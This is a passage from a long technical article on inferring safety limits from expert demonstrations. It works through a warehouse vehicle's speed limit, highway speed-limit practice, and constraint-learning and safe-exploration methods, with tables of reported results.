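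Equipment can have the same effect as a habit. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent teachers whose control interface forces them to move a robot slowly and in separate segments. Its method estimates how close each situation is to the goal and rewards progress, so the robot can find faster ways to do the task than the teachers showed. This works well if only the interface slowed the teachers down. If some of the slowness was deliberate caution, the method could teach the robot to ignore that caution.

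Evidence from the drivers' goals can separate a limit from a habit, but only if the drivers pursue those goals well. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges that if the experts are less than optimal, its method will probably find some other constraint under which the demonstrations do look optimal.

Learning the goals and the limit together doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that infinitely many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. One group of researchers got a unique answer by assuming that both are weighted sums of known features. That answer is only as reliable as the assumption, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

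### Runs that never reach the log

If a warehouse records only its successful runs, the resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose drivers use all speeds up to the 10 km/h limit equally often, but faster runs jostle the load more, and supervisors discard any run that draws a complaint. The chance that a run enters the log is 50% at 5 km/h, 10% at 9 km/h and zero at the limit.

This filter turns evenly spread speeds into a log with a tail exponent of 2. The highest of ten logged runs then averages 7.3 km/h instead of 9.1, and the correction that assumes even spread raises it only to 8.0. More data would eventually close the gap to the limit, because speeds just below it still have some chance of entering the log, but no amount of data would be enough if supervisors deleted every run above 8 km/h.

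Recording only successes can also set the boundary too high, because a successful run isn't necessarily a safe one. If driving at 10.5 km/h makes the load slide off on one trip in 20, the other 19 trips look like good demonstrations. If ten drivers each made one trip at that speed, there would be a 60% chance that none of them lost a load.

Liu and colleagues avoided this second error in their benchmark by checking each simulated run against the true limit, which they knew because they had set it, and discarding the runs that broke it. The warehouse could filter its runs this way only if it already knew the true limit.

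### Thousands of readings from ten runs

If the vehicle logs its speed every second, ten five-minute runs produce 3,000 readings. An engineer who treats these as independent demonstrations will add almost no margin, because the correction for even spread shrinks from 0.8 to 0.003 km/h and the 95% upper limit falls from 10.8 to 8.01 km/h. The engineer would also claim with 95% confidence that a boundary at the maximum covers 99.9% of future driving, when ten independent runs justify claiming only 74% coverage at that confidence.

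Readings taken a second apart are nearly the same, and a driver's mood, load and route affect a whole run, so the effective sample size is much closer to ten than to 3,000. It could be smaller if a few drivers made all the runs. With three drivers who each always drive up to a personal ceiling, the 95% upper limit is 21.7 km/h, twice the figure for ten independent runs.

The highway benchmark has a similar structure. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios, each with fewer than 1,000 time steps. Scenarios from the same recording share a stretch of road and probably similar traffic, so the number of scenarios overstates the number of independent examples, and the number of time steps would overstate it far more.

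### Different limits in one log

Suppose the safe limit is 10 km/h on a dry floor and 6 km/h on a wet one, but the log doesn't record whether the floor was wet. Drivers can see which it is and keep to the right limit each time. If seven of the ten runs took place on dry floors, there is a 97% chance that the highest speed in the log is above 6 km/h. That highest speed averages 8.8 km/h, so a boundary set there would allow the vehicle to go almost 3 km/h too fast on a wet floor.

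Every driver in this example obeyed the limit, yet the boundary causes false permits. Recording ten times as many runs in the same proportions would raise the average maximum to 9.9 km/h, making the boundary better for dry floors and more dangerous for wet ones.

Separating the two kinds of run fixes this error but leaves less data for each. With three wet-floor runs, the highest speed observed is 4.5 km/h on average, and a boundary there would block a quarter of later wet-floor runs. The engineer also has to know which conditions matter. One method in Liu and colleagues' survey splits each demonstration into segments and learns a separate goal and constraint for each. Each constraint is simpler, but a segment contains less evidence than the whole run.

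### Demonstrations that break the limit

Demonstrators don't always follow the rules. In a 2015 survey cited by the US National Transportation Safety Board, 89% of drivers said that going 10 mph over the limit on a residential street was unacceptable, but 45% admitted doing so in the past 30 days.

A single violation can raise the sample maximum by any amount. If one of the warehouse's ten drivers reached 12 km/h, the maximum would be 12 km/h, the corrected estimate 13.2 km/h and the 95% upper limit 16.2 km/h. Larger samples are more likely to include a violation. If 5% of runs break the limit, the chance of at least one violation is 40% in ten runs and 99.4% in a hundred.

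Errors in the speed sensor have a similar effect, because the highest reading tends to be one with a large upward error. Suppose every driver holds exactly 8 km/h and the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 km/h. The highest reading averages 8.3 km/h among ten runs and 8.6 km/h among a thousand.

Trimming the highest values is the simplest remedy. If all ten runs were clean and evenly spread up to 10 km/h, dropping the fastest would lower the average boundary from 9.1 to 8.2 km/h and raise the share of later runs it blocks from 9% to 18%. In a large log, the engineer has to trim a fixed share of the runs instead of a fixed number, because the number of violations grows with the log.

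Trimming 5% makes the boundary settle at the limit in the long run only if exactly 5% of runs broke the limit. If only 2% did, the boundary settles at 9.7 km/h for evenly spread speeds and 6.9 km/h for cautious drivers with a tail exponent of 3. If 10% did, it settles above the limit. Speeds alone aren't enough to determine the true share, so trimming protects against a single bad run but introduces a permanent error if the guessed share is wrong.

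Another remedy gives suspicious runs less weight. This helps methods that learn from averages, but not a plain maximum, which stays the same even if a run counts a tenth as much. *SafeMIL* (2025) applies the remedy to simulated robots that learn from a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable runs. Plain imitation was less safe when the mixture contained violations. SafeMIL, which weights whole runs, was safer than every method it was compared with on the tasks with speed limits, though another method did better on one navigation task. SafeMIL requires examples of unacceptable runs, which the warehouse doesn't have.

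Preferences are easier to collect than labels marking exactly where a run went wrong. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method that learns constraints from demonstrations sorted into better and worse groups. But if everyone prefers the slower runs out of habit, the learned constraint will reflect that habit.

The warehouse could also use a soft constraint that lets 5% of runs exceed the boundary. One fast run in 20 would then no longer have to raise the boundary, but the controller could also exceed it in one run out of 20. This may be acceptable for tire wear, but it is a poor way to limit collisions.

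Another option is to correct the demonstrations before learning from them. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic (2026) changes the parts of a run that break a formal rule until the run satisfies it, then uses the repaired runs to guide a reinforcement learner. The method works on simulated navigation tasks, but someone has to write the rule first, so it can't discover an unknown limit.

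Small measurement errors cause a different problem for methods that use the slope of the demonstrator's cost. If a driver drives exactly at a limit of 8.0 km/h, a sensor reading of 7.9 makes it appear that the limit isn't restricting the driver, while a reading of 8.1 makes it appear that the driver broke it. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) replaces the strict conditions with penalties that grow as behavior nears or crosses a limit. With noisy demonstrations from three simulated systems, this gave better estimates of the demonstrator's goals than traditional ways of relaxing the conditions. The method takes the limits as known, so it helps infer goals but not the limits themselves.

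### Experiments with bad demonstrations

Liu and colleagues measured how violations in the demonstrations affect four methods. They made the simulated experts act at random some of the time, which produced sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs broke the true limit. As that share rose, the trained robots broke the limit much more often and earned less reward in the runs that obeyed it.

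The two methods that degraded most both train a network to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's. The neural version of Scobee and Sastry's maximum entropy method degraded least, although it got much worse when 80% of the runs contained violations.

The method that holds up best can still be less safe. In a test where a two-legged robot had to stay on one side of a line, the maximum entropy method let the robot cross it in 40% of runs, even after learning from the benchmark's standard demonstrations. With one of the two more fragile methods, the robot crossed it in none. A warehouse that expects few violations might reasonably prefer that fragile method if it can check how many there are.

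The same benchmark also tested random disturbances to the robots' movements, a kind of noise that doesn't come from expert misbehavior. The methods generally tolerated disturbances with a spread of 0.001 or 0.01 in the simulator's units, but began to fail at around 0.1. Moderate disturbances reduced violations for two of the methods by leading them to learn stricter constraints. Noise can therefore make a learned boundary too tight or too loose, depending on its source.

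### Relearning from behavior that earlier limits shaped

A warehouse might update its boundary every month from the latest runs. But once the first boundary takes effect, nobody can drive faster than it allows, so later recordings partly reflect the boundary itself.

Suppose behavior always fills the allowed range evenly, and the warehouse resets the limit each month to the highest of ten new runs. The maximum averages 10/11 of the current limit, so after five rounds the limit averages

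(10/11)⁵ ≈ 0.62

of its original value. A limit of 10 km/h falls to 6.2, although nothing about the vehicle or the floor has changed. Each round blocks some permitted speeds, and those speeds are then missing from the next round's data.

Adding a margin reverses the drift. The following table starts from a limit of 10 km/h and assumes that drivers use the full range of speeds the boundary allows, even if part of it is unsafe.

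| Rule applied to ten new runs each round | Average change per round | Average limit after five rounds (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | −9.1% | 6.2 |
| Geary's | −2.6% | 8.8 |
| Unbiased | 0% | 10.0 |
| 95% upper limit | +22.7% | 27.8 |

The upper confidence limit drifts outward because each round counts the previous margin as permitted behavior and adds another. The unbiased rule stays at 10 km/h on average, but its random errors accumulate. Their standard deviation grows from 0.9 km/h after one round to 2.1 km/h after five, so the speed limit at an individual warehouse could end up far too high or too low.

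Larger samples slow the drift but don't stop it. A limit reset each round to the highest recorded speed halves in about seven rounds with ten runs per round, and in about 70 with a hundred. Keeping the recordings from before the first boundary prevents the boundary from shrinking, because the highest speed in the combined log can never fall, but it doesn't correct the original 2 km/h bias.

The warehouse can also record when a driver asks for more speed than the controller allows. That record shows only that the driver wanted to exceed the boundary, so the engineer shouldn't count the boundary speed as the driver's choice. Without these records, the engineer can't tell a month in which the controller held back every driver from one in which nobody wanted to go faster.

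Software permissions can shrink in the same way. If an administrator rebuilds an AI agent's allowlist every three months from recent activity, a yearly job that gets onto the list will be dropped before it is next due.

### Speed limits set from drivers' speeds

Road authorities have long learned speed limits from drivers' behavior. The usual US method measures the 85th-percentile speed, the speed at or below which 85% of vehicles travel in free-flowing traffic. Engineers were using it to adjust limits as early as the 1940s, according to the NTSB's 2017 study of speeding.

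The method effectively trims the fastest 15% of demonstrations, so a few reckless drivers can't move its estimate of the limit far. For ten warehouse speeds spaced evenly from 5.3 to 8.0 km/h, it would give about 7.6 km/h. For cautious drivers with a tail exponent of 3 and a true limit of 10 km/h, the estimate would settle at 4.7 km/h.

The justification for basing speed limits on the 85th-percentile speed is that most drivers choose reasonable speeds for the conditions. Research published in 1964 supported this practice, finding that drivers going much faster or slower than most had a disproportionate share of crashes on rural highways. But the NTSB concluded that there is no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed has the lowest crash rate on all types of road. The National Academies' *Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool* (2021) reports that crashes on suburban and urban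 roads were lowest when operating speeds were within 5 mph of the average, and therefore recommends considering the median speed too.

How engineers collect speeds also affects the result. Under the same guide, they should measure only in dry weather, outside peak hours and away from traffic signals. This keeps congestion from lowering the figure, but the sample then provides little information about speeds on wet roads or in heavy traffic. The guide also calls for a new segment wherever the number of lanes or the surroundings change, so that roads with different limits aren't pooled. It sets minimum segment lengths, from 0.3 miles for the slowest roads to 6.2 miles for limits of 70 mph or more, because too many short segments would make the limit change too often.

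Road limits can drift upward even without an added margin, because a sign doesn't physically stop anyone from exceeding it. The National Academies guide describes how this could happen:

1. Drivers choose a speed somewhat above the posted limit, expecting the police to tolerate it.
2. A speed study finds that the 85th-percentile speed is above the limit.
3. The authority raises the limit to match.
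4. Drivers go faster again, keeping the same distance above the new limit, and the next study recommends another increase.

How far this "speed creep" goes depends on how strongly drivers respond. If speeds rise by a fraction f of each increase in the limit, and the 85th-percentile speed starts g above the limit, repeatedly raising the limit to match adds a total of

g/(1 − f)

When f is 1, the limit never stops rising. When f is smaller, the increases shrink and the limit settles.

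In Utah, raising the limit from 75 to 80 mph on some rural highways increased average speeds by 3.1 mph, according to a study that the NTSB cites. If the 85th-percentile speed responded equally, f would be 0.62, and an initial gap of 5 mph would eventually raise the limit by about 13 mph. In a separate Federal Highway Administration study, changing posted limits altered speeds by less than 1.5 mph. If those changes were at least 5 mph, f was below 0.3, and the same gap would raise the limit by about 7 mph at most. According to the National Academies guide, speeds usually rise by only a fraction of the increase in the limit, so the evidence supports some speed creep but not an unlimited rise.

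Changing one speed limit can bias the data used to set others. In the Utah study, speeds also rose by 2.6 mph at three nearby locations where the limit was still 75 mph. A later speed study there would have measured faster driving and led to a higher recommended limit, even though the road hadn't changed. The NTSB also describes a 45-mile stretch of Texas highway where the limit rose from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 mph in 2012. Those increases alone don't show whether drivers sped up in response.

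Official guidance now gives observed speeds less weight. The NTSB recommended removing the national guidance that speed limits should be within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual for road signs and signals, kept that guidance only for freeways, expressways and rural highways, and only after engineers have considered crashes, road design, surroundings and other factors. Under the manual, engineers should also review past speed studies for trends. If the 85th-percentile speed keeps rising, they should consider enforcement or changes to the road, which interrupts the cycle of raising the limit to match faster driving.

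Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues (2025), in *Speed Limit Setting Handbook*, likewise advise against using the 85th-percentile speed alone to set limits on urban and suburban arterials and rural main streets. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Setting Speed Limits* explains that the figure describes how people drive and doesn't by itself establish what speed is appropriate. However, the Texas Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits* bases limits on the 85th-percentile speed even where it exceeds the speed implied by the road's design.

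An alternative, the safe system approach, starts from the injuries a crash would cause. The NTSB cites estimates that a pedestrian has a 5% chance of dying when hit at 20 mph, 45% at 30 mph and 85% at 40 mph. Cities that use this approach choose a target speed from such figures and then design the street to slow drivers to that speed.

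## How should the costs of the two errors set the margin?

How far the boundary should go beyond 8.0 km/h depends on how much worse it is to let the vehicle drive too fast than to slow it down for no reason. Suppose each km/h by which the boundary exceeds the true limit costs a, and each km/h by which it falls short costs c. For a boundary b and a true limit L, the expected cost is

a · E[b − L, if positive] + c · E[L − b, if positive]

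Raising the boundary slightly adds cost at the rate a if the limit is below b and saves cost at the rate c if the limit is above b. At the best boundary, the two balance:

a · P(L < b) = c · P(L > b)

The chance that the limit is above the boundary should therefore be a/(a + c). For evenly spread runs and the 1/L prior, that chance is (m/b)ⁿ, and solving for b gives

b = m(1 + c/a)^(1/n)

| Relative cost | Best boundary for ten runs (km/h) | Chance that it is too high |
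|---|---|---|
| False blocks cost 19 times as much | 10.79 | 95% |
| Equal | 8.57 | 50% |
| False permits cost 4 times as much | 8.18 | 20% |
| False permits cost 9 times as much | 8.08 | 10% |
| False permits cost 99 times as much | 8.01 | 1% |

If the two errors are equally bad, Geary's rule gives the best boundary. The 95% upper limit is best only if blocking a safe speed is 19 times as bad as allowing an unsafe one. Anyone who chooses the unbiased estimate of 8.8 km/h is implicitly treating a false block as 1.6 times as bad as a false permit.

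If the warehouse is unsure of the ratio, it should lean toward the lower boundary. When false permits cost nine times as much, having no margin raises the expected cost only 5% above that of the best boundary, but using Geary's rule more than doubles it. All of this depends on the posterior, which biased sampling can make badly wrong.

People may also find it hard to put numbers on a and c. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers the severity of violations from how people rank groups of runs. In one simulated task, entering one region carried a penalty of 10 and entering another a penalty of 100. The method identified both regions from 60 good runs, 60 bad ones and 60 very bad ones. Its penalty estimates became much more accurate when it was also given that the gap between bad and very bad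 was about four times the gap between good and bad.

Papadimitriou and Brown's method can also estimate a limit on a single variable. When a simulated running robot had to stop before position 8, the method's estimate of that limit had a mean squared error of 0.073, or a typical error of about 0.3. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* had a mean squared error of almost 70 because it put the limit close to where the robot started. But Papadimitriou and Brown's method learned from 100 bad runs as well as 100 good ones, and the warehouse has no bad runs to learn from.

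### A fixed cost for any violation

Some harms don't depend on the size of the violation. If a load falls on someone, it may not matter whether the vehicle was 0.1 or 1 km/h over the limit. Suppose a boundary that is too high by any amount costs K. The expected cost is then

K · P(L < b) + c · E[L − b, if positive]

Just above the sample maximum, the posterior density is n/m. A small step s beyond m therefore adds Ksn/m to the expected cost and saves cs, so it pays only if

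c > Kn/m

For the warehouse, n/m is 1.25, so a first step is worthwhile only if each km/h of blocked speed costs more than 1.25 times as much as an accident. If a blocked km/h costs $1,000 over the vehicle's lifetime, the accident must cost less than $800.

A larger step doesn't help either. The expected cost rises until b reaches Kn/c and then falls, because once the boundary is probably too high, raising it further adds little to the chance of an accident. The best choice is therefore either no margin or no limit at all. Having no margin is better whenever K is more than cm/(n − 1), which is $889 here. If the harm also grows with the size of the violation, removing the limit is no longer an option, but the condition for the first step stays the same.

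More data strengthens the case against a margin. A boundary 0.1 km/h above the observed maximum has a 12% chance of exceeding the true limit after ten runs and a 71% chance after a hundred.

This result depends on drivers being spread evenly up to the limit. If they thin out near the limit, with a tail exponent above 1, the posterior density starts from zero at 8.0 km/h, and a small enough margin is always better than none, however severe the accident. But the warehouse would have to know the tail exponent to take advantage of this.

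### When the boundary should be below the fastest run

Let q be the probability that the fastest driver broke the limit, which would make 8.0 km/h itself too fast. The limit is above 8.0 km/h with probability 1 − q, so the best boundary is below 8.0 whenever q is more than c/(a + c). If a false permit is nine times as bad as the other error, that threshold is 10%. If q is 20% and the second-fastest run reached 7.7 km/h, the best boundary is about 7.84 km/h. Scobee and Sastry warn that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that otherwise it may learn a looser one.

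The boundary may also belong inside the data if harm rises gradually instead of starting at a limit. Suppose damage to the goods adds 2 cents to the 1 cent for wear and energy in the earlier cost formula. The cheapest speed then falls from 10 to 6.9 km/h, even though 8.0 km/h was not forbidden. A related problem arises with soft constraints, which hold only on average. If the boundary were set at the experts' worst run, a controller could do every time what the experts did only occasionally.

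Imprecise control is a third reason. If a vehicle's actual speed varies around its set speed with a standard deviation of 0.2 km/h, the set speed has to be about 7.7 km/h to keep the vehicle at or below 8 km/h 95% of the time. Slow reactions matter more. At the blind corner where drivers could see 2.5 m ahead, a controller that starts braking 0.2 seconds later than they did would have to travel at 7.4 km/h instead of 8.

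### Tight or loose?

The main argument for a tight boundary is that people can usually undo a false block but not always a false permit. A false block might delay a delivery by a few minutes, while a false permit might cause a collision that injures someone for life. False blocks are also easier to notice. A supervisor may complain about a vehicle that is too slow, but a boundary that is too high may go unnoticed until a load slides off.

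Supporters of looser boundaries can reply that people notice a false block only when they want the blocked behavior. That may not happen until the task changes, as the grid experiments by Liu and colleagues suggested. A block can also be dangerous in itself. In the 1964 highway research, unusually slow drivers had more than their share of crashes too.

A boundary that is too tight can make a system nearly useless. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) argue that a robot usually can't stay within the region that every possible constraint permits, because the region is too small or in disconnected pieces. In a simulated maze where a route within that region did exist, it required almost five times as much control effort, by their measure, as a route that accepted some uncertainty.

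Users may also respond to a tight boundary by switching it off. Suppose false permits cost nine times as much as false blocks, and without a boundary the vehicle would drive at its top speed of 16 km/h. The expected cost is 0.89c with a boundary at 8.0 km/h, 1.93c with one at 8.57 km/h and about 64c with none. If nobody disables the looser boundary, it has the lower expected cost once the chance that someone disables the tighter one exceeds about 1.7%. Constraint-learning experiments don't show whether users would disable a tight boundary that often, because the agents in them can't remove their own boundaries.

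The warehouse could lock the setting, which answers the last objection, but it would still bear the losses from every false block. Where possible, it is better to locate the limit more accurately, since that reduces both errors. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) looks for straight-line limits under which the demonstrations come as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions for optimality. In simulations, the inferred limits were less conservative than those from a recent alternative, with comparable safety. The method requires knowing exactly how the machine moves and what the demonstrator was trying to minimize.

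### Planning with a range of possible limits

A controller doesn't have to commit to one boundary. The method behind the maze result keeps every constraint that could explain the demonstrations and uses all of them to plan:

1. Find all the constraints under which each demonstration is better than small variations of itself.
2. Give each of them a probability, using a prior and ruling out every constraint that doesn't fit.
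3. Plan a route that has at least a chosen probability of being safe, or one with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety.
4. Update the probabilities as the robot senses its surroundings, and plan again if necessary.

The third step lets the acceptable risk depend on the job, since an urgent delivery might justify more risk than a routine one. Suppose the vehicle's limit is between 8.0 and 9.2 km/h, the range inferred from the drivers' goals with a 4% allowance for imperfect driving, and every limit in that range is equally probable. Driving at 8.3 km/h then has a 25% chance of exceeding the limit. If the warehouse accepts a 10% chance, the vehicle can drive at up to 8.12 km/h.

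Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that could explain it, so new runs change these probabilities only if they rule out some of those constraints. The posterior (m/t)ⁿ, by contrast, becomes more concentrated near 8.0 km/h with each additional run.

One of their tests resembles the warehouse problem. A simulated quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight, which put an unknown limit on how hard it could safely push. A single demonstration showed that values up to 97.85 were safe, but left uncertain both the values between 97.85 and 100 and the size of an obstacle. The first plan risked exceeding the control limit to fly over the obstacle, whatever its size, with other routes ready in case the limit turned out to be lower.

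This approach averaged 0.54 violations per trial. A planner that sampled possible constraints and obeyed as many as it could averaged 1.30, and an optimistic planner that avoided only what was certainly forbidden averaged 9.10. In the maze, this approach had a cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for the route that was safe under every possible constraint and 5.51 for another optimistic planner, which often explored a dead end.

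Both tests favored the method because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the same probabilities that the method used for planning. The drone in the maze could also detect obstacles from two meters away, so it could test a risky route without hitting anything. The warehouse vehicle has no such warning of a speed limit and might detect it only by losing a load.

In another test, the list of possible constraints was wrong. A simulated robot arm reaching around a shelf hit a box that its model didn't include. The collision was a false permit, although it was harmless in a simulation. The software then determined that no single box-shaped obstacle could explain all the evidence, added a second one and found a new route. The arm moved through a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and 143.31 for an optimistic planner.

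Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise calculate a probability distribution over constraints instead of choosing one. Their method can learn from fragments of runs and from imperfect demonstrators. They report that it produces more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. They also suggest using the distribution to train policies that remain safe under many of the possible constraints.

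### Choosing a confidence level

A distribution over constraints does not determine how cautious to be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user set this in advance by choosing a confidence level. Its method, CA-ICRL, aims to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence.

In CA-ICRL, a neural network compares each new run with every expert run and adds up the evidence that the new run is safe or unsafe. The totals determine a probability distribution for the share of people who would judge the run safe. CA-ICRL then uses a value below the distribution's average, which the true share should reach or exceed with the chosen confidence. With eight pieces of evidence for safety and none against, the average is 0.90, but the value at 90% confidence is 0.77. With 80 pieces for safety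 and none against, that value rises to 0.97. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser boundary at the same confidence.

The user can also check whether there are enough expert demonstrations. If the agent can't earn the required reward under the learned constraint, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence. When Subramanian and colleagues raised the required reward for a simulated walking robot from 1,000 to 2,000 at 80% confidence, the number of demonstrations needed rose.

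CA-ICRL was tested on five simulated robots, with each experiment repeated 50 times. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of runs broke the limit on every robot except a pendulum, whose task was hard for every method. On the walking robot at 80% confidence, fewer than 20% of runs broke the limit with 100, 200 or 300 expert runs, and reward increased with the number of expert runs. With 150 expert runs, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

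CA-ICRL usually earned more reward than the earlier methods despite its caution. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that an agent that starts out cautious doesn't have as much bad behavior to unlearn. Their reward measure also counts only runs without violations, which favors safer methods.

Having 70% confidence in the boundary doesn't imply that at most 30% of runs will break the limit, because if the warehouse's boundary is too high, the vehicle might break the limit on every run. The match between the two percentages on these tasks is therefore encouraging but not guaranteed, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule out violations.

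They found that a confidence of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between violations and reward. In the cost model, the right confidence is a/(a + c), so these levels imply that a false permit is only 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a false block. That might be reasonable for worn tires, but not for collisions with people. For the vehicle, raising the confidence from 70% to 90% lowers the boundary from 8.29 to 8.08 km/h.

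The direction of the confidence is also easy to get wrong. A cautious boundary for the gap between two cars has to be larger than the true safe minimum, but Subramanian and colleagues' driving example describes a gap that the true minimum equals or exceeds 90% of the time. That gap would usually be too short.

Zhang and colleagues object that uncertainty-aware methods of this kind still need online data, so the learner has to try things out before it knows the limit. Subramanian and colleagues used simulators for this, but note that accurate ones are hard to build for tasks such as driving. They also assume that the experts never make mistakes.

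### Trading reward for safety step by step

Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, estimates the probability p that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones and adds a penalty of log p when the state looks unfamiliar, rather than drawing an explicit boundary. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 100%, −0.7 when p is 50% and −4.6 when p is 1%. It applies in addition to the lower value that SafeQIL gives to undemonstrated actions, and it helps the agent learn to return to familiar states.

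Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with the same learner trained without these safety terms. The table lists the average reward, then the average safety cost.

| Task | No safety terms | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling within a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
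| Pushing an object | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92%, but it also lost more than half of the reward on the first two tasks and all of it on the other two. The tradeoff was worst on the navigation task, where the reward fell by about 80% and the safety cost by 30%. The button-pressing result is unreliable because the standard deviation of its safety cost over three repetitions was 73, larger than the average.

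Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned the methods to improve the balance between reward and cost. Doing the same in the warehouse would require measuring violations of a limit that is still unknown.

The human demonstrator earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks without any violations, so safety did not require giving up much of the reward that SafeQIL lost on those tasks. On the pushing task, the human also earned five times as much as the learner without safety terms, so at least some of the shortfall there came from poor skill at the task, which changing the margin would not fix.

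## Can a boundary be widened safely by testing or asking?

The warehouse can collect more data instead of extrapolating from the same ten runs. It can ask its drivers for runs that would reveal more about the limit, or let the vehicle try speeds above 8.0 km/h and measure what happens.

### Asking for a more informative run

Suppose the warehouse asks a driver to make an urgent delivery. An hour is again worth $60, and wear and energy are at 1 cent, so the cheapest speed is 14.4 km/h. If the driver is within 4% of perfect and still goes at 8.0 km/h, the limit is between 8.0 and 8.4 km/h, compared with 8.0 to 9.2 km/h for an ordinary delivery. A 10% allowance for imperfect driving gave no upper bound before, but it now puts the limit at or below 9.1 km/h.

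If the driver reaches 8.6 km/h instead, the boundary can rise to 8.6 without extrapolation. But people in a hurry are also more tempted to break a limit, so the faster run is good evidence only if the driver would rather be late than break the limit.

GP-ACL, the December 2025 method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, chooses such requests automatically. It picks where a trip should start and end, and the expert decides how to get there. Each round has five steps:

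1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where the constraint restricted earlier demonstrations, and in which direction.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to those points. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate everywhere, with more uncertainty farther from the data.
3. Draw several possible boundaries at random from the model, and find the point on each where the model is least certain.
4. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them should run along the boundary there. A second layout covers places where the boundary curves inward.
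5. Add the expert's path to the data.

The next table compares GP-ACL with choosing the start and goal at random. It gives the share of test points that each approach wrongly labeled safe or unsafe.

| Simulated machine | Random requests | GP-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0.9% | 0% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 5.8% | 0.8% |
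| Point moving in a plane, rectangular obstacle | 3.1% | 2.4% |

Both approaches labeled most of each obstacle's interior correctly. In the unicycle tests, GP-ACL's advantage came mainly from points near the edges, the points that matter for setting a margin. For the rectangle, however, it did little better than random requests.

The simulated experts were planning algorithms that minimized a known cost, so these results are weak evidence of how well people would answer. The method may also request something unsafe. For most of the start and goal points it chose, it required only a 55% probability, according to its own model, that the point was safe, and for some start points only 30%. A human expert would therefore need to be free to refuse.

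### Small steps with a safety measurement

Testing is less risky if the vehicle can measure how close it came to an accident. Suppose a sensor records the clearance between the load and the edge of the platform after a standard turn, and the warehouse requires at least 2 cm. At 8.0 km/h, the clearance is 8 cm. An engineer knows that each extra km/h can reduce it by at most 5 cm. A bound like this on how fast a quantity can change is called a Lipschitz constant, written L.

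If f(v) is the clearance at a tested speed v, and h is the required clearance, a new speed v′ is certain to be safe when

f(v) − L · |v′ − v| ≥ h

Here 8 − 5(v′ − 8) has to be at least 2, so every speed up to 9.2 km/h is safe. The vehicle can test 9.2 km/h, measure the clearance there and calculate the next step.

Suppose the clearance really falls by 3 cm per km/h, so the true limit is 10 km/h. The table shows the highest speed the rule approves after each measurement, if the vehicle always tests that speed next.

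| Measurements | L = 5 (valid) | L = 30 (valid but too cautious) | L = 2 (too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 8.20 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 9.68 | 8.38 | |
| 3 | 9.87 | 8.54 | |
| 4 | 9.95 | 8.69 | |

With L = 5, each step covers 60% of the remaining distance to the limit, so the vehicle never crosses it and gets within 0.1 km/h of it in four measurements. With L = 30, getting that close takes 29 measurements. With L = 2, the first step takes the vehicle to 11 km/h, and the load goes over the edge.

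The ten recorded runs can't safely supply the constant. Sideways force in a turn grows with the square of speed, so the clearance might fall slowly up to 8 km/h and quickly above that. If the recordings suggested a slope of 1 cm per km/h, the rule would approve 14 km/h. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reject estimating the constant by testing when every violation must be avoided, because the tests would already have to be safe. Assuming a worst-case constant doesn't work well either, because it is typically so large that it prevents the safe region from growing (*Transductive Active Learning*, 2024).

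Some hazards also occur without any earlier change in the measurement. A load held by friction may not move until it suddenly slides off, and in that case no useful constant exists.

### What current methods assume

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses this rule to tune machines and medical treatments. Because its measurements are noisy, it replaces f(v) with the lower end of a confidence range calculated by a Gaussian process. Among the settings classified as safe, it selects those that might perform best or enlarge the safe region, then tests the one with the widest confidence range.

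The confidence range is a second source of error because its correct width depends on a bound on the unknown function's overall roughness. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that bound from realistic knowledge except in trivial cases. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times under each of three settings, using one artificial function and a valid Lipschitz constant.

| Width of the confidence range | Runs with a safety violation |
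|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Calculated, with roughness set too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated, with the true roughness | 0 |

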